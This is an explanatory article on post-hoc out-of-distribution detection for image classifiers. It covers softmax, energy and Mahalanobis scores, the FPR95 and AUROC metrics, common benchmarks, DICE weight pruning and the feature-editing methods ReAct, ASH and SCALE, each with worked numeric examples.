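# Detecting out-of-distribution images by sparsifying a classifier's last layer and by nearest-neighbour distance

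## The detection problem, the baseline scores and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model was trained on. Image classifiers need it because they assign every input to one of their known classes. A network with ten classes, all of them animals or vehicles, divides all its probability among those ten, so it labels a photograph of an apple as an animal or vehicle, sometimes with a probability close to 1. Images of the same classes and kind as those in the training set are in-distribution (ID), while the apple is OOD. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) gives the example of a driving system that fails to recognise an object missing from its training data.

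A post-hoc detector identifies out-of-distribution images without retraining the classifier. Some change what passes through the network's last layer. DICE, for example, sets many of that layer's weights to zero. Others, such as the k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score, measure how far the network's features for an image are from its features for the training images.

Several neighbouring fields work on close variants of the task. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as training on some classes of a dataset and holding out the rest as unknowns, and novelty detection as the extreme case with a single known class. Anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training data.

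### From image to softmax

Let x be an image and C the number of classes. All layers but the last turn x into a vector h(x) of m non-negative or signed numbers, the penultimate features. The last layer holds a weight matrix W with m rows and C columns and a bias vector b with C entries. It computes one raw score, or logit, per class:

$$f_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} W_{ic}\,h_i(x) + b_c, \qquad \text{or in short} \qquad f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b.$$

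The product of weight and activation, $W_{ic}h_i(x)$, is the contribution of unit i to class c. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many ImageNet tests use, m is 2,048 and C is 1,000, so W holds just over two million weights. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability.

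Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the exponential magnifies those differences. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 99.3%. Logits of 12 and 7 produce that figure, and so do logits of 2 and −3, although the network responded far more strongly in the first case. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%.

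*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input can drive a ReLU network's top probability towards 1. ReLU activations replace negative values by zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. If we multiply an input by a growing factor, it eventually stays inside one region, where each logit changes linearly with the factor. Unless two classes share the same linear coefficients, the gap between the largest logit and the others then grows without limit for almost every starting input, and the top probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. It shows that nothing in the architecture forces confidence down far from the training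 data, but how confident a network is on a real photograph of an unknown object has to be measured.

### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold λ. It accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. The user sets λ using only ID images, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of them. The original last layer can then label the accepted images, so the classifier's accuracy on them does not change.

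*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for these detectors, proposes a formal definition in which a distribution is OOD if some region contains almost all of its probability and almost none of the ID distribution's. In practice, researchers take a public dataset whose categories are not on the classifier's list and treat every image in it as OOD. This is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of categories don't overlap, and audits have found images of the classifier's known classes in such datasets.

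### Three baseline scores

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the score of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x).$$

A classifier's confidence can help detect unknown images even when it is high on them, as long as ID images tend to score higher. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test with CIFAR-10 as the known data and scene photographs as the unknown, the average top probability on the scenes was 72%, yet a random CIFAR-10 image outscored a random scene 95% of the time. For the digit classifier tested on typeface characters, the figure was 85%.

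**The energy score** uses the size of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the free energy E(x) as the negative of the quantity below, so for them low energy marks an ID image. With the sign turned round, a higher value means more in-distribution:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)} = -E(x).$$

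This is a smooth version of the largest logit. The two-class example from above gives about 12.01 for logits of 12 and 7 and 2.01 for logits of 2 and −3, where MSP gave the same value twice. The exact relation between the scores is

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single pair they selected, a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number. MSP was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score has no parameters to tune in this form and is still used. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, applies it to an existing classifier in place of MSP.

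Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score is "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs. They start from the usual training loss, $-f_y(x) + S_{\text{energy}}(x)$, where y is the true class. Gradient descent on this loss raises the true class's logit and lowers the others. Since the true logit dominates the sum inside the energy score, they conclude that training raises the energy score of ID images overall. This argument is incomplete, because adding the same number to every logit of an image leaves the loss unchanged but raises the energy score by that number. The loss alone therefore does not determine the level of the score, so the evidence for using the score has to come from measurements.

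**The Mahalanobis score** leaves the logits aside and works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all. From N training images, $N_c$ of them in class c, they estimate

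$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top,$$

and score a test image by its distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c\; -(h(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary little. All classes share one Σ because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, single classes usually have too few examples for a stable estimate. On ImageNet, each class has roughly 1,200 training images and the features have 2,048 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has no inverse.

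Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with a known result that if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. A softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian classes, however, and they write only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They also report that assigning each image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance matched the softmax classifier's accuracy, which they take as support. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for multivariate normality in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and the test rejected normality at the 0.05 level. This does not show how much detection suffers, since a test on many images can pick up small departures from normality, but it gave Sun and colleagues their reason to look for a distance that assumes no distribution.

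The name "Mahalanobis" covers more than one detector. The full version from Lee and colleagues adds two steps to the plain score. It shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and it combines the scores of several layers using weights fitted on validation images. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unknown, the plain score detected 54.5% of the unknowns and the full version 96.4%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. Comparisons between papers are unreliable unless both use the same version.

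### FPR95 and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If nine images in ten are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Papers on OOD detection mostly report two other metrics.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold: it equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is chance and 100% perfect separation. Take ten made-up scores:

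| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.9, 3.2 |
| Five OOD images | 6.1, 4.6, 3.9, 2.5, 1.8 |

With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is the lowest ID score, 3.2. Three of the five OOD images score at least that much, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC is the fraction of the 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the ID image scores higher. The four highest ID images each score higher than all five OOD images, and the last scores higher than two, which gives 22 of 25 pairs, or 88%.

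The ID image that scored 3.2 accounts for all of the error. If it had scored 5.0, FPR95 would have dropped to 20%, but AUROC would have risen only to 96%. FPR95 depends on the low tail of the ID scores and AUROC on the entire ordering, so one can improve while the other gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over six OOD sets fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On the Textures set, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%, but AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%. Even with the energy score, the detector still accepts a third of the OOD images on average when its threshold is set to reject 5% of the ID images.

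FPR95 can mislead because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. The definition above treats ID as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. For the list of ten scores, FPR@95 is 20% and FPR95 is 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### The benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images of much higher resolution. A classifier trained on one of these datasets is tested on the following sets.

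| Known classes | Collection | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Usual six sets | Textures, SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes), LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN (scenes) |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | OpenOOD v1.5 | Near: the other CIFAR set, Tiny ImageNet. Far: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1k | Usual four sets | iNaturalist (species photographs), SUN (scenes), Places (scenes), Textures |
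| ImageNet-1k | OpenOOD v1.5 | Near: SSB-hard, NINCO. Far: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The usual lists vary a little. Sun and colleagues leave out LSUN-Resize, and Zhang and colleagues exclude it because its images have obvious resizing artefacts that make them trivial to detect. The four ImageNet sets are subsets whose categories were chosen not to overlap with ImageNet's. Sun and Li took this selection from an earlier method called MOS. Averages over such lists can hide large differences between test sets. On one of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 9.24% on SVHN and 83.50% on Places365.

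Near-OOD images are hard to tell from the known classes, and far-OOD images are easy to tell apart. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues group the sets by content, because bottles and apples resemble CIFAR's objects more than digits or surface patterns do. They found no clear rule like this for ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so they sorted the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Low near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore partly a result of the definition, though the ranking of detectors within the group is still informative. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers picked by hand. OpenOOD uses 45,000 of ImageNet's validation images as known images and keeps the other 5,000 for tuning. On a ResNet-50, the energy score beat MSP on the far sets, with an AUROC of 89.47% against 85.23%,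 but not on the near sets, where energy reached 75.89% and MSP 76.02%.

### New classes and changed appearances

An image can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift introduces a new class, such as an apple for the animal-and-vehicle classifier. A covariate shift changes the appearance of a known class, as when a photo of a dog is blurry. The blurry photo is still ID under the label-based definition because its class is in the training data.

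Most OOD test sets differ from the training data in both content and style. House numbers differ from CIFAR's animals and vehicles in content, but also in colour, texture and framing, so a detector may score well by reacting to style. CIFAR-100 is a cleaner test for a CIFAR-10 classifier because both sets come from the same collection, Tiny Images, which keeps style differences small.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether detectors still accept known classes when the pictures change, as a good detector should. They added corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) and a newly collected test set (ImageNet-V2) to ImageNet's ID test images. MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because a person would still recognise a dog in an altered picture. However,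 the classifier often mislabels such pictures, so its accuracy fell from 76.18% to 54.35% on the enlarged test set. A detector that rejects these pictures breaks the definition, but it also withholds some labels that would have been wrong.

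## Pruning the final layer's weights: DICE

DICE, short for Directed Sparsification, sets most of the weights in a trained classifier's last layer to zero and computes the energy score using the rest. It leaves the penultimate features unchanged. Sun and Li designed it after comparing how the features of ID and OOD images contribute to the same logit.

### Contributions on known and unknown images

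Sun and Li plotted the contributions that make up the "airplane" logit of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Each contribution is a weight times its unit's activation, and the units were sorted by their average contribution on ID images. On ID images, a small group of units supplied most of the logit and the others added little. On OOD images, many of those other units also contributed, by amounts that varied from image to image. Each of these contributions hardly changes the logit, but the network adds up several hundred of them, and on some OOD images the total can be high enough to push the energy score into the range of ID images.

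This suggests leaving the weights of such units out of the score. Doing so reduces the logits of ID images only slightly and removes a source of random variation from those of OOD images. Sun and Li also analyse this variation in a lemma about the variance of the output. The plot covers one class of one network, so it illustrates the idea but cannot show how many detection errors this noise causes.

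### The algorithm

DICE needs a measure of how much each weight usually contributes. Let $w_c$ be column c of the weight matrix W, which holds the m weights of class c. For each class, DICE multiplies these weights by the features of a training image, element by element, and averages the result over all N training images:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_c \odot h(x_n) = w_c \odot \bar h, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(x_n).$$

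The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The second equality holds because the weights are the same for every image, so the features need to be averaged only once. The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_C$ are the columns of the contribution matrix V, which is m × C, like W.

DICE then picks the k largest entries of the whole matrix V and records them in a mask M:

$$M_{ic} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_{ic} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of all } mC \text{ entries},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

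Multiplying W by this mask sets the other weights to zero. The bias stays, and the masked logits go into the usual energy score:

$$f^{\text{DICE}}(x) = (M \odot W)^\top h(x) + b, \qquad S_{\text{DICE}}(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c^{\text{DICE}}(x)}.$$

The sparsity parameter is the fraction of weights that DICE removes:

$$p = 1 - \frac{k}{mC}.$$

With p = 0 the mask removes nothing, and DICE is the same as the plain energy score. Sun and Li's code for the pruning step has three lines, which find a percentile of V, build the mask and multiply. In the notation of the Python library NumPy, they amount to:

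```
threshold = np.percentile(V, 100 * p)
M = V > threshold
W_masked = M * W
```

DICE ranks the weights of the whole matrix together, so classes can keep different numbers of weights. If all the weights of one class had small average contributions, DICE would remove them all, and that class's logit would equal its bias for every image.

DICE also ranks contributions by signed value, so it prunes the weights with the most negative contributions first. Rectified features cannot be negative, so a negative weight can never have a positive average contribution. If p is 0.7 and at most 70% of the weights are negative, DICE removes every negative weight whose unit is ever active on the training images, including weights that strongly lower a logit on ID images. "Unimportant" is therefore a loose description of the pruned weights.

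Finally, the average for class c runs over the training images of all classes. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on airplanes and 0 on everything else. Its mean activation is 0.5 in a balanced dataset with ten classes and 0.005 in one with a thousand. The weight from this unit to "airplane" could then rank below the weight from a unit that is moderately active on every image, although the first unit distinguishes airplanes far better. *ITP* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a method that builds on DICE, avoids this problem by averaging the contributions to each class over training images of that class only.

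### A worked example

The following numbers are constructed for illustration. A network has three units and two classes, with mean features $\bar h = (2, 1, 1)$ and no bias. The weights are $w_1 = (1, 0.5, -1)$ for class 1 and $w_2 = (-0.5, 1, 0.5)$ for class 2. Multiplying each weight by the mean activation of its unit gives V:

| Unit | Mean activation | Weight to class 1 | Average contribution | Weight to class 2 | Average contribution |
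|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If DICE keeps four of the six weights, p is 1 − 4/6, or one third. The two weights with an average contribution of −1 go, which leaves (1, 0.5, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1, 0.5) for class 2. An ID image with features close to the mean and an OOD image that does not activate unit 3 then score as follows:

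| Image | Features | Logits before | Energy score before | Logits after | Energy score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (2.2, 0.9, 1.0) | 1.65 and 0.30 | 1.88 | 2.65 and 1.40 | 2.90 |
| OOD | (1.5, 0.8, 0) | 1.90 and 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.90 and 0.80 | 2.19 |

Before pruning, the OOD image has the higher score, so no threshold can accept the ID image and reject the OOD one. After pruning, the ID image scores higher, and any threshold between 2.19 and 2.90 separates the two.

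The change comes mostly from removing the weight of −1 between unit 3 and class 1. This raises the first logit by 1.0 for the ID image but leaves it unchanged for the OOD image, whose unit 3 has zero activation. Removing the weight to class 2 also raises the ID image's logit more, but the difference is smaller. The second logit rises by 1.1 for the ID image and by 0.75 for the OOD image.

In *ITP*, Xu and Yang argue that such pruning generally works because the weights with the lowest average contributions on ID images tend to contribute more on OOD images. Removing them therefore lowers the logits of OOD images more, or raises them less, than those of ID images. But choosing weights this way guarantees only that their average contribution on ID images is low, since their contribution on OOD images depends on those images.

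In the same network, pruning has the opposite outcome for another made-up OOD image, with features (2, 1, 2). Before pruning, its energy score is 1.47, below the ID image's 1.88. This image activates unit 3 strongly, so the weight of −1 lowers its first logit. Removing that weight raises its score to 2.97, above the ID image's new score of 2.90, so the two images are now ranked in the wrong order. Whether DICE helps on balance therefore depends on how real OOD images activate real networks.

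### Choosing the sparsity parameter

The user has to choose p before running the detector on any real OOD images. Sun and Li use images of Gaussian noise as stand-ins. They try several values of p and choose the one that best separates the noise from ID images. This gave p = 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and p = 0.7 for ImageNet.

These fractions leave very different numbers of weights. The CIFAR network, a DenseNet-101, has 342 penultimate features, so its last layer has 3,420 weights for CIFAR-10. With p = 0.9, DICE keeps 342 of them, about 34 per class on average. On ResNet-50 for ImageNet, p = 0.7 leaves 614,400 weights, about 614 per class.

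Anyone can generate noise, and tuning p on it uses no information about the OOD test sets. However, noise has none of the objects, edges or textures of a photograph, so the best p for noise may not be the best for a picture of an unknown animal. Ablations can measure how much performance depends on p.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that methods such as DICE typically rely on a set of outlier images to choose their parameter. In their comparison, they tuned DICE and related methods on held-out OOD images and reported each method at its best setting. This favours DICE more than tuning on noise does, because a user rarely has examples of the unknown images to come. Two papers can therefore report different results for DICE on the same network simply because they used different values of p.

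The DICE code in pytorch-ood, a Python library of OOD detectors, takes p as a percentage (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.dice*), so the setting for ImageNet is 70. A user who enters 0.7 instead removes only 0.7% of the weights and gets almost the plain energy score.

### What DICE stores and computes

Preparing the detector takes one pass of the training images through the network to average their features. The code in pytorch-ood follows the formula closely. It computes one mean feature vector, multiplies it by the weights, finds a single quantile over the whole matrix of products, and keeps the weights whose products exceed it. DICE needs no class labels for this, as Guglielmo and Masana note in their comparison of methods. The library accepts labels, but only to exclude images the user has marked as OOD.

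After this step the user can discard the training images and their features and keep the masked weight matrix, which for ResNet-50 takes about 8 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Storing only the mask, at one bit per weight, takes about 256 kilobytes. The user also has to keep the original matrix, since the classifier still uses it to label images.

For each test image, DICE adds one step, which multiplies the feature vector by the masked weight matrix. On ResNet-50, this takes about two million scalar multiplications if the zeros are not skipped, compared with roughly four billion for the whole network. The masked and original layers use the same feature vector, so the network computes it only once. DICE uses sparsity to improve the score. Unlike pruning for compression, it does not make the classifier smaller or faster.

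### Classification accuracy

DICE uses the masked layer only for the energy score. The original layer still labels the accepted images, so their labels stay the same.

Labelling images with the masked layer would lower accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet with p = 0.7, Sun and Li report that it falls from 75.20% to 73.82%, a net loss of about 690 correct labels among the 50,000 validation images. In the worked example, pruning changes the third image's label from class 2 to class 1, because class 1 then has the larger logit.

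An accuracy loss of 1.38 points is small for a layer with 70% of its weights removed, which suggests that the remaining weights carry most of the information about the known classes. The small loss is weaker evidence about detection, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while the energy score depends on how large the logits are. Pruning can therefore change the scores a great deal without changing most of the predicted labels.

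### When the remaining weights cause the error

DICE assumes that problems on OOD images come from weights with low average contributions. Two later papers by Xu and Yang found problems among the weights that DICE keeps. For *ITP*, they compared the contributions of one weight on ID and OOD images, using a weight important for recognising airplanes in a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, and found that its contribution was sometimes abnormally high on OOD images. Because DICE applies the same mask to every image and doesn't limit activations, such a contribution enters the logit in full.

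Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeat the airplane plot on a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. They also find that a few weights dominate the logit, but in their plot OOD images can trigger those weights too. They conclude that depending on so few weights makes a classifier easier to mislead, whereas Sun and Li treat the same concentration as a reason to drop the other weights. Both can be true, because an OOD image may produce noise in many weak contributions and also an excessive value in a strong one. Pruning by average contribution can remove the noise but not the excessive value.

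*ITP* adds a test for the excessive values. For each weight, it estimates the mean $\mu_{ic}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ic}$ of the contribution over the training images of class c. It first removes the weights with the lowest means, much as DICE does. Then, for each test image separately, it also removes any weight for which

$$\frac{W_{ic}h_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}} > \lambda,$$

where λ is a limit that the user sets. Suppose a weight contributes 0.8 on average to "airplane", with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an OOD image produces a contribution of 2.0, it lies six standard deviations above the mean. DICE would add all of it to the logit, but *ITP* with a limit of 3 would add nothing. The price is a second parameter to tune and, for each weight, a record of what counts as excessive. Like DICE, *ITP* can use the original layer to label the accepted images.

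In the 2026 paper, Xu and Yang also tested directly how much harm the largest contributions do. They capped them in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, without retraining it or removing any weights, and computed the energy score. Average FPR95 on the far-OOD sets fell from 56.59% to 53.66%, but the results varied by about three points between training runs, so this gain is uncertain. On the near-OOD sets FPR95 rose from 55.62% to 60.28%, well outside that variation. Large contributions evidently also help to recognise ID images, so limiting them can make detection worse. The paper's main proposal is to apply the cap during training as well, so that the network learns to spread its decisions over more weights, but this requires retraining the classifier, so the method is no longer post-hoc.

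Averaging can cause another problem in networks whose penultimate features can be negative. Guglielmo and Masana point out that many newer architectures have such features, including vision transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. DICE can still run on these networks, and Guglielmo and Masana list it as applicable to transformers. But suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on half of the training images and −3 on the other half. Its mean activation is zero, so all of its weights get an average contribution of zero, even though the unit changes the logits on every image. This cannot happen with rectified features, which are never negative, because a unit's mean activation is zero only if its activation was zero on every training image.

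Sun's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, supervised by Li, presents DICE next to ReAct, which acts on activations instead of weights. ReAct caps abnormally high activations before they reach the last layer, so it limits the large contributions that DICE lets through.

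## Clipping, pruning and rescaling the features: ReAct, ASH, SCALE and later methods

ReAct, ASH and SCALE leave the last layer's weights alone and change the features that enter it. For each image they replace h(x) with an edited vector $\tilde h(x)$ and usually take the energy score of the resulting logits:

$$\tilde f(x) = W^\top \tilde h(x) + b.$$

*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls such detectors activation-shaping methods. They differ in how they compute $\tilde h$.

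### ReAct: a cap on every activation

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the penultimate features of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures and on OOD species photographs from iNaturalist. On the ImageNet pictures, the average activation was nearly the same for all 2,048 units. On the OOD photographs the averages varied far more from unit to unit, with sharp peaks at some of them. A few very large activations can push a logit up and make the network overconfident, so ReAct cuts them off at a constant c:

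$$\tilde h_i(x) = \min(h_i(x),\, c).$$

The cap c is a percentile of the activations on ID images, and the same value applies to every unit. Sun, Guo and Li use the 90th percentile on both CIFAR and ImageNet, so one ID activation in ten exceeds the cap. For ResNet-50 this gives c = 1.00, so an activation of 0.4 is unchanged and an activation of 3 becomes 1. They chose the percentile from seven candidates using images of Gaussian noise in place of OOD images, as Sun and Li later did for DICE. They also checked that noise produces a similarly uneven, peaked pattern of activations, which gives some reason to tune ReAct on it.

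When an activation $h_i$ exceeds the cap c, clipping changes the logit of class c′ by $-W_{ic'}(h_i - c)$, which raises the logit if the weight is negative. ReAct improves detection only if clipping lowers the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images on balance. Clipping also reduces some ID activations, and ImageNet accuracy falls from 75.08% to 73.75% if the clipped features are also used for classification. As with DICE, the user can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the original features.

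ReAct can be applied to any layer, but Sun, Guo and Li found it most effective on the penultimate one. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, so their activations are similar for ID and OOD images.

### ASH: keeping only an image's strongest activations

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the hypothesis that the features of a modern network contain far more than classification requires. ASH, short for activation shaping, therefore removes most of them. Its threshold t is the p-th percentile of the activations of the test image itself, so every image has its own threshold. Let Q be the sum of all the image's activations, $Q_p$ the sum of those above t, and $n_p$ their number. All three versions of ASH set the activations below t to zero and differ in what they do with the rest:

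| Version | An activation $h_i$ above t becomes | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-P (prune) | $h_i$ | The strongest units are enough to recognise a known class |
| ASH-B (binarise) | $Q/n_p$ | Which units are strongest matters more than their exact values |
| ASH-S (scale) | $h_i\, e^{Q/Q_p}$ | The remaining units should make up for what pruning removed |

ASH-B spreads the image's total activation, Q, evenly over the remaining units. The summary of ASH-B in Guglielmo and Masana instead gives each unit the mean of the remaining activations, $Q_p/n_p$, which is smaller.

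A percentile of 90 means something very different here than in ReAct. ReAct trims roughly the top tenth of the activations, while ASH deletes the bottom nine tenths, which leaves about 205 of ResNet-50's 2,048 units. The best settings of Djurisic and colleagues depend on the dataset and the version:

| Known classes | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85 | 90 |

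ASH-B fails if p is too low. At p = 0, it gives every unit the same activation for a given image, which keeps only the information in the image's total activation.

Djurisic and colleagues want to compute both the label and the OOD score from one edited feature vector, so a loss of accuracy matters more to them than to a user who computes the two separately. Deleting 90% of the activations with ASH-S lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.13% to 74.98%. This supports their view that most of the feature vector is redundant for classification, but it does not explain why deleting activations should help detect unknown images.

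### SCALE: rescaling without pruning

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, argue, with a proof under assumptions about the activations, that the scaling in ASH-S helps and the pruning does harm. SCALE therefore keeps every activation and multiplies them all by the factor from ASH-S:

$$\tilde h_i(x) = e^{r}\, h_i(x) \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad r = \frac{Q}{Q_p} = \frac{\sum_i h_i(x)}{\sum_{h_i(x) > t} h_i(x)}.$$

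On ImageNet, SCALE sets p to 85, so $Q_p$ sums the largest 15% of the activations. The ratio r is higher when activation is spread more evenly over the units. If the top 15% of units hold 80% of the total, r is 1.25 and SCALE multiplies the features by 3.5, whereas if they hold half, r is 2 and the factor is 7.4. With rectified features, r cannot fall below 1, so the factor is at least 2.7. SCALE relies on ID images having higher ratios than OOD images, and a histogram in Xu and colleagues' paper shows this clearly for ImageNet against iNaturalist.

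The effect on the score is easy to bound if the bias is zero. Multiplying the features by $e^r$ then multiplies every logit by $e^r$, and

$$e^{r}\max_c f_c(x) \;\le\; S_{\text{SCALE}}(x) \;\le\; e^{r}\max_c f_c(x) + \log C.$$

For ImageNet, log C is 6.9, which matters little once the largest logit is well above zero and has been multiplied by the factor. SCALE's score is then roughly the product of two signals, the size of the largest logit and the evenness of the activations. Temperature scaling, an older technique for calibrating a classifier's confidence, divides every image's logits by the same number, so it does not use the evenness of the activations.

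Xu and colleagues also say that SCALE cannot change the predicted label, because it multiplies all activations by the same factor. This is exactly true only if the classes have equal biases, since SCALE does not scale the bias. Suppose the features contribute 1.0 to one class and 1.2 to another, and the biases are 0.3 and 0. The first class scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. Tripling the features makes the second class score higher, 3.6 to 3.3. Such reversals require the original scores to be close, and Xu and colleagues report the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.18%, with and without SCALE.

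Multiplying the logits themselves removes even this possibility. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave the features unchanged and use

$$\tilde f_c(x) = \left(\frac{Q}{Q_p}\right)^{2} f_c(x).$$

The factor is positive and the same for all classes, so the largest logit stays the largest. With a DenseNet-101, average FPR95 was 12.13% for CIFAR-10 and 37.55% for CIFAR-100, compared with 12.57% and 38.99% for SCALE. Replacing the exponential with a square evidently makes little difference, and the useful information is in the ratio.

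ReAct, ASH and SCALE all edit the features using rules that were designed by hand and tested. VRA and related work instead derive the shape of the edit by optimisation, according to *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters.

### One feature vector through each method

Suppose an image has features (4, 0.6, 2, 1, 0.4). The ReAct cap is 2.5, and the other methods use a percentile of 60, which keeps the two largest of the five activations. The total Q is 8 and the top two sum to 6, so r is 8/6 ≈ 1.33 and $e^r$ is about 3.79.

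A classifier with one class, whose weights are all 1 and whose bias is zero, shows how the edits change a score. Its logit is the sum of the features, which is also the energy score because there is only one class. A second image's features, (2, 1.2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4), also sum to 8 but are more even. Its top two activations sum to 3.8, so r is 2.11 and $e^r$ is 8.21.

| Method | Edited features of the peaked image | Score of the peaked image | Score of the even image |
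|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0.6, 2, 1, 0.4) | 8 | 8 |
| ReAct | (2.5, 0.6, 2, 1, 0.4) | 6.5 | 8 |
| ASH-P | (4, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | 3.8 |
| ASH-B | (4, 0, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| ASH-S | (15.17, 0, 7.59, 0, 0) | 22.76 | 31.20 |
| SCALE | (15.17, 2.28, 7.59, 3.79, 1.52) | 30.35 | 65.67 |

ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE all rank the even image above the peaked one, even though ReAct lowers the largest activation and the other two raise it. ReAct cuts the peak, and SCALE gives an image with a peak a smaller multiplier. ASH-P ranks the peaked image higher because it removes more than half of the even image's activation but only a quarter of the peaked image's. The scaling step in ASH-S is strong enough to reverse that ranking.

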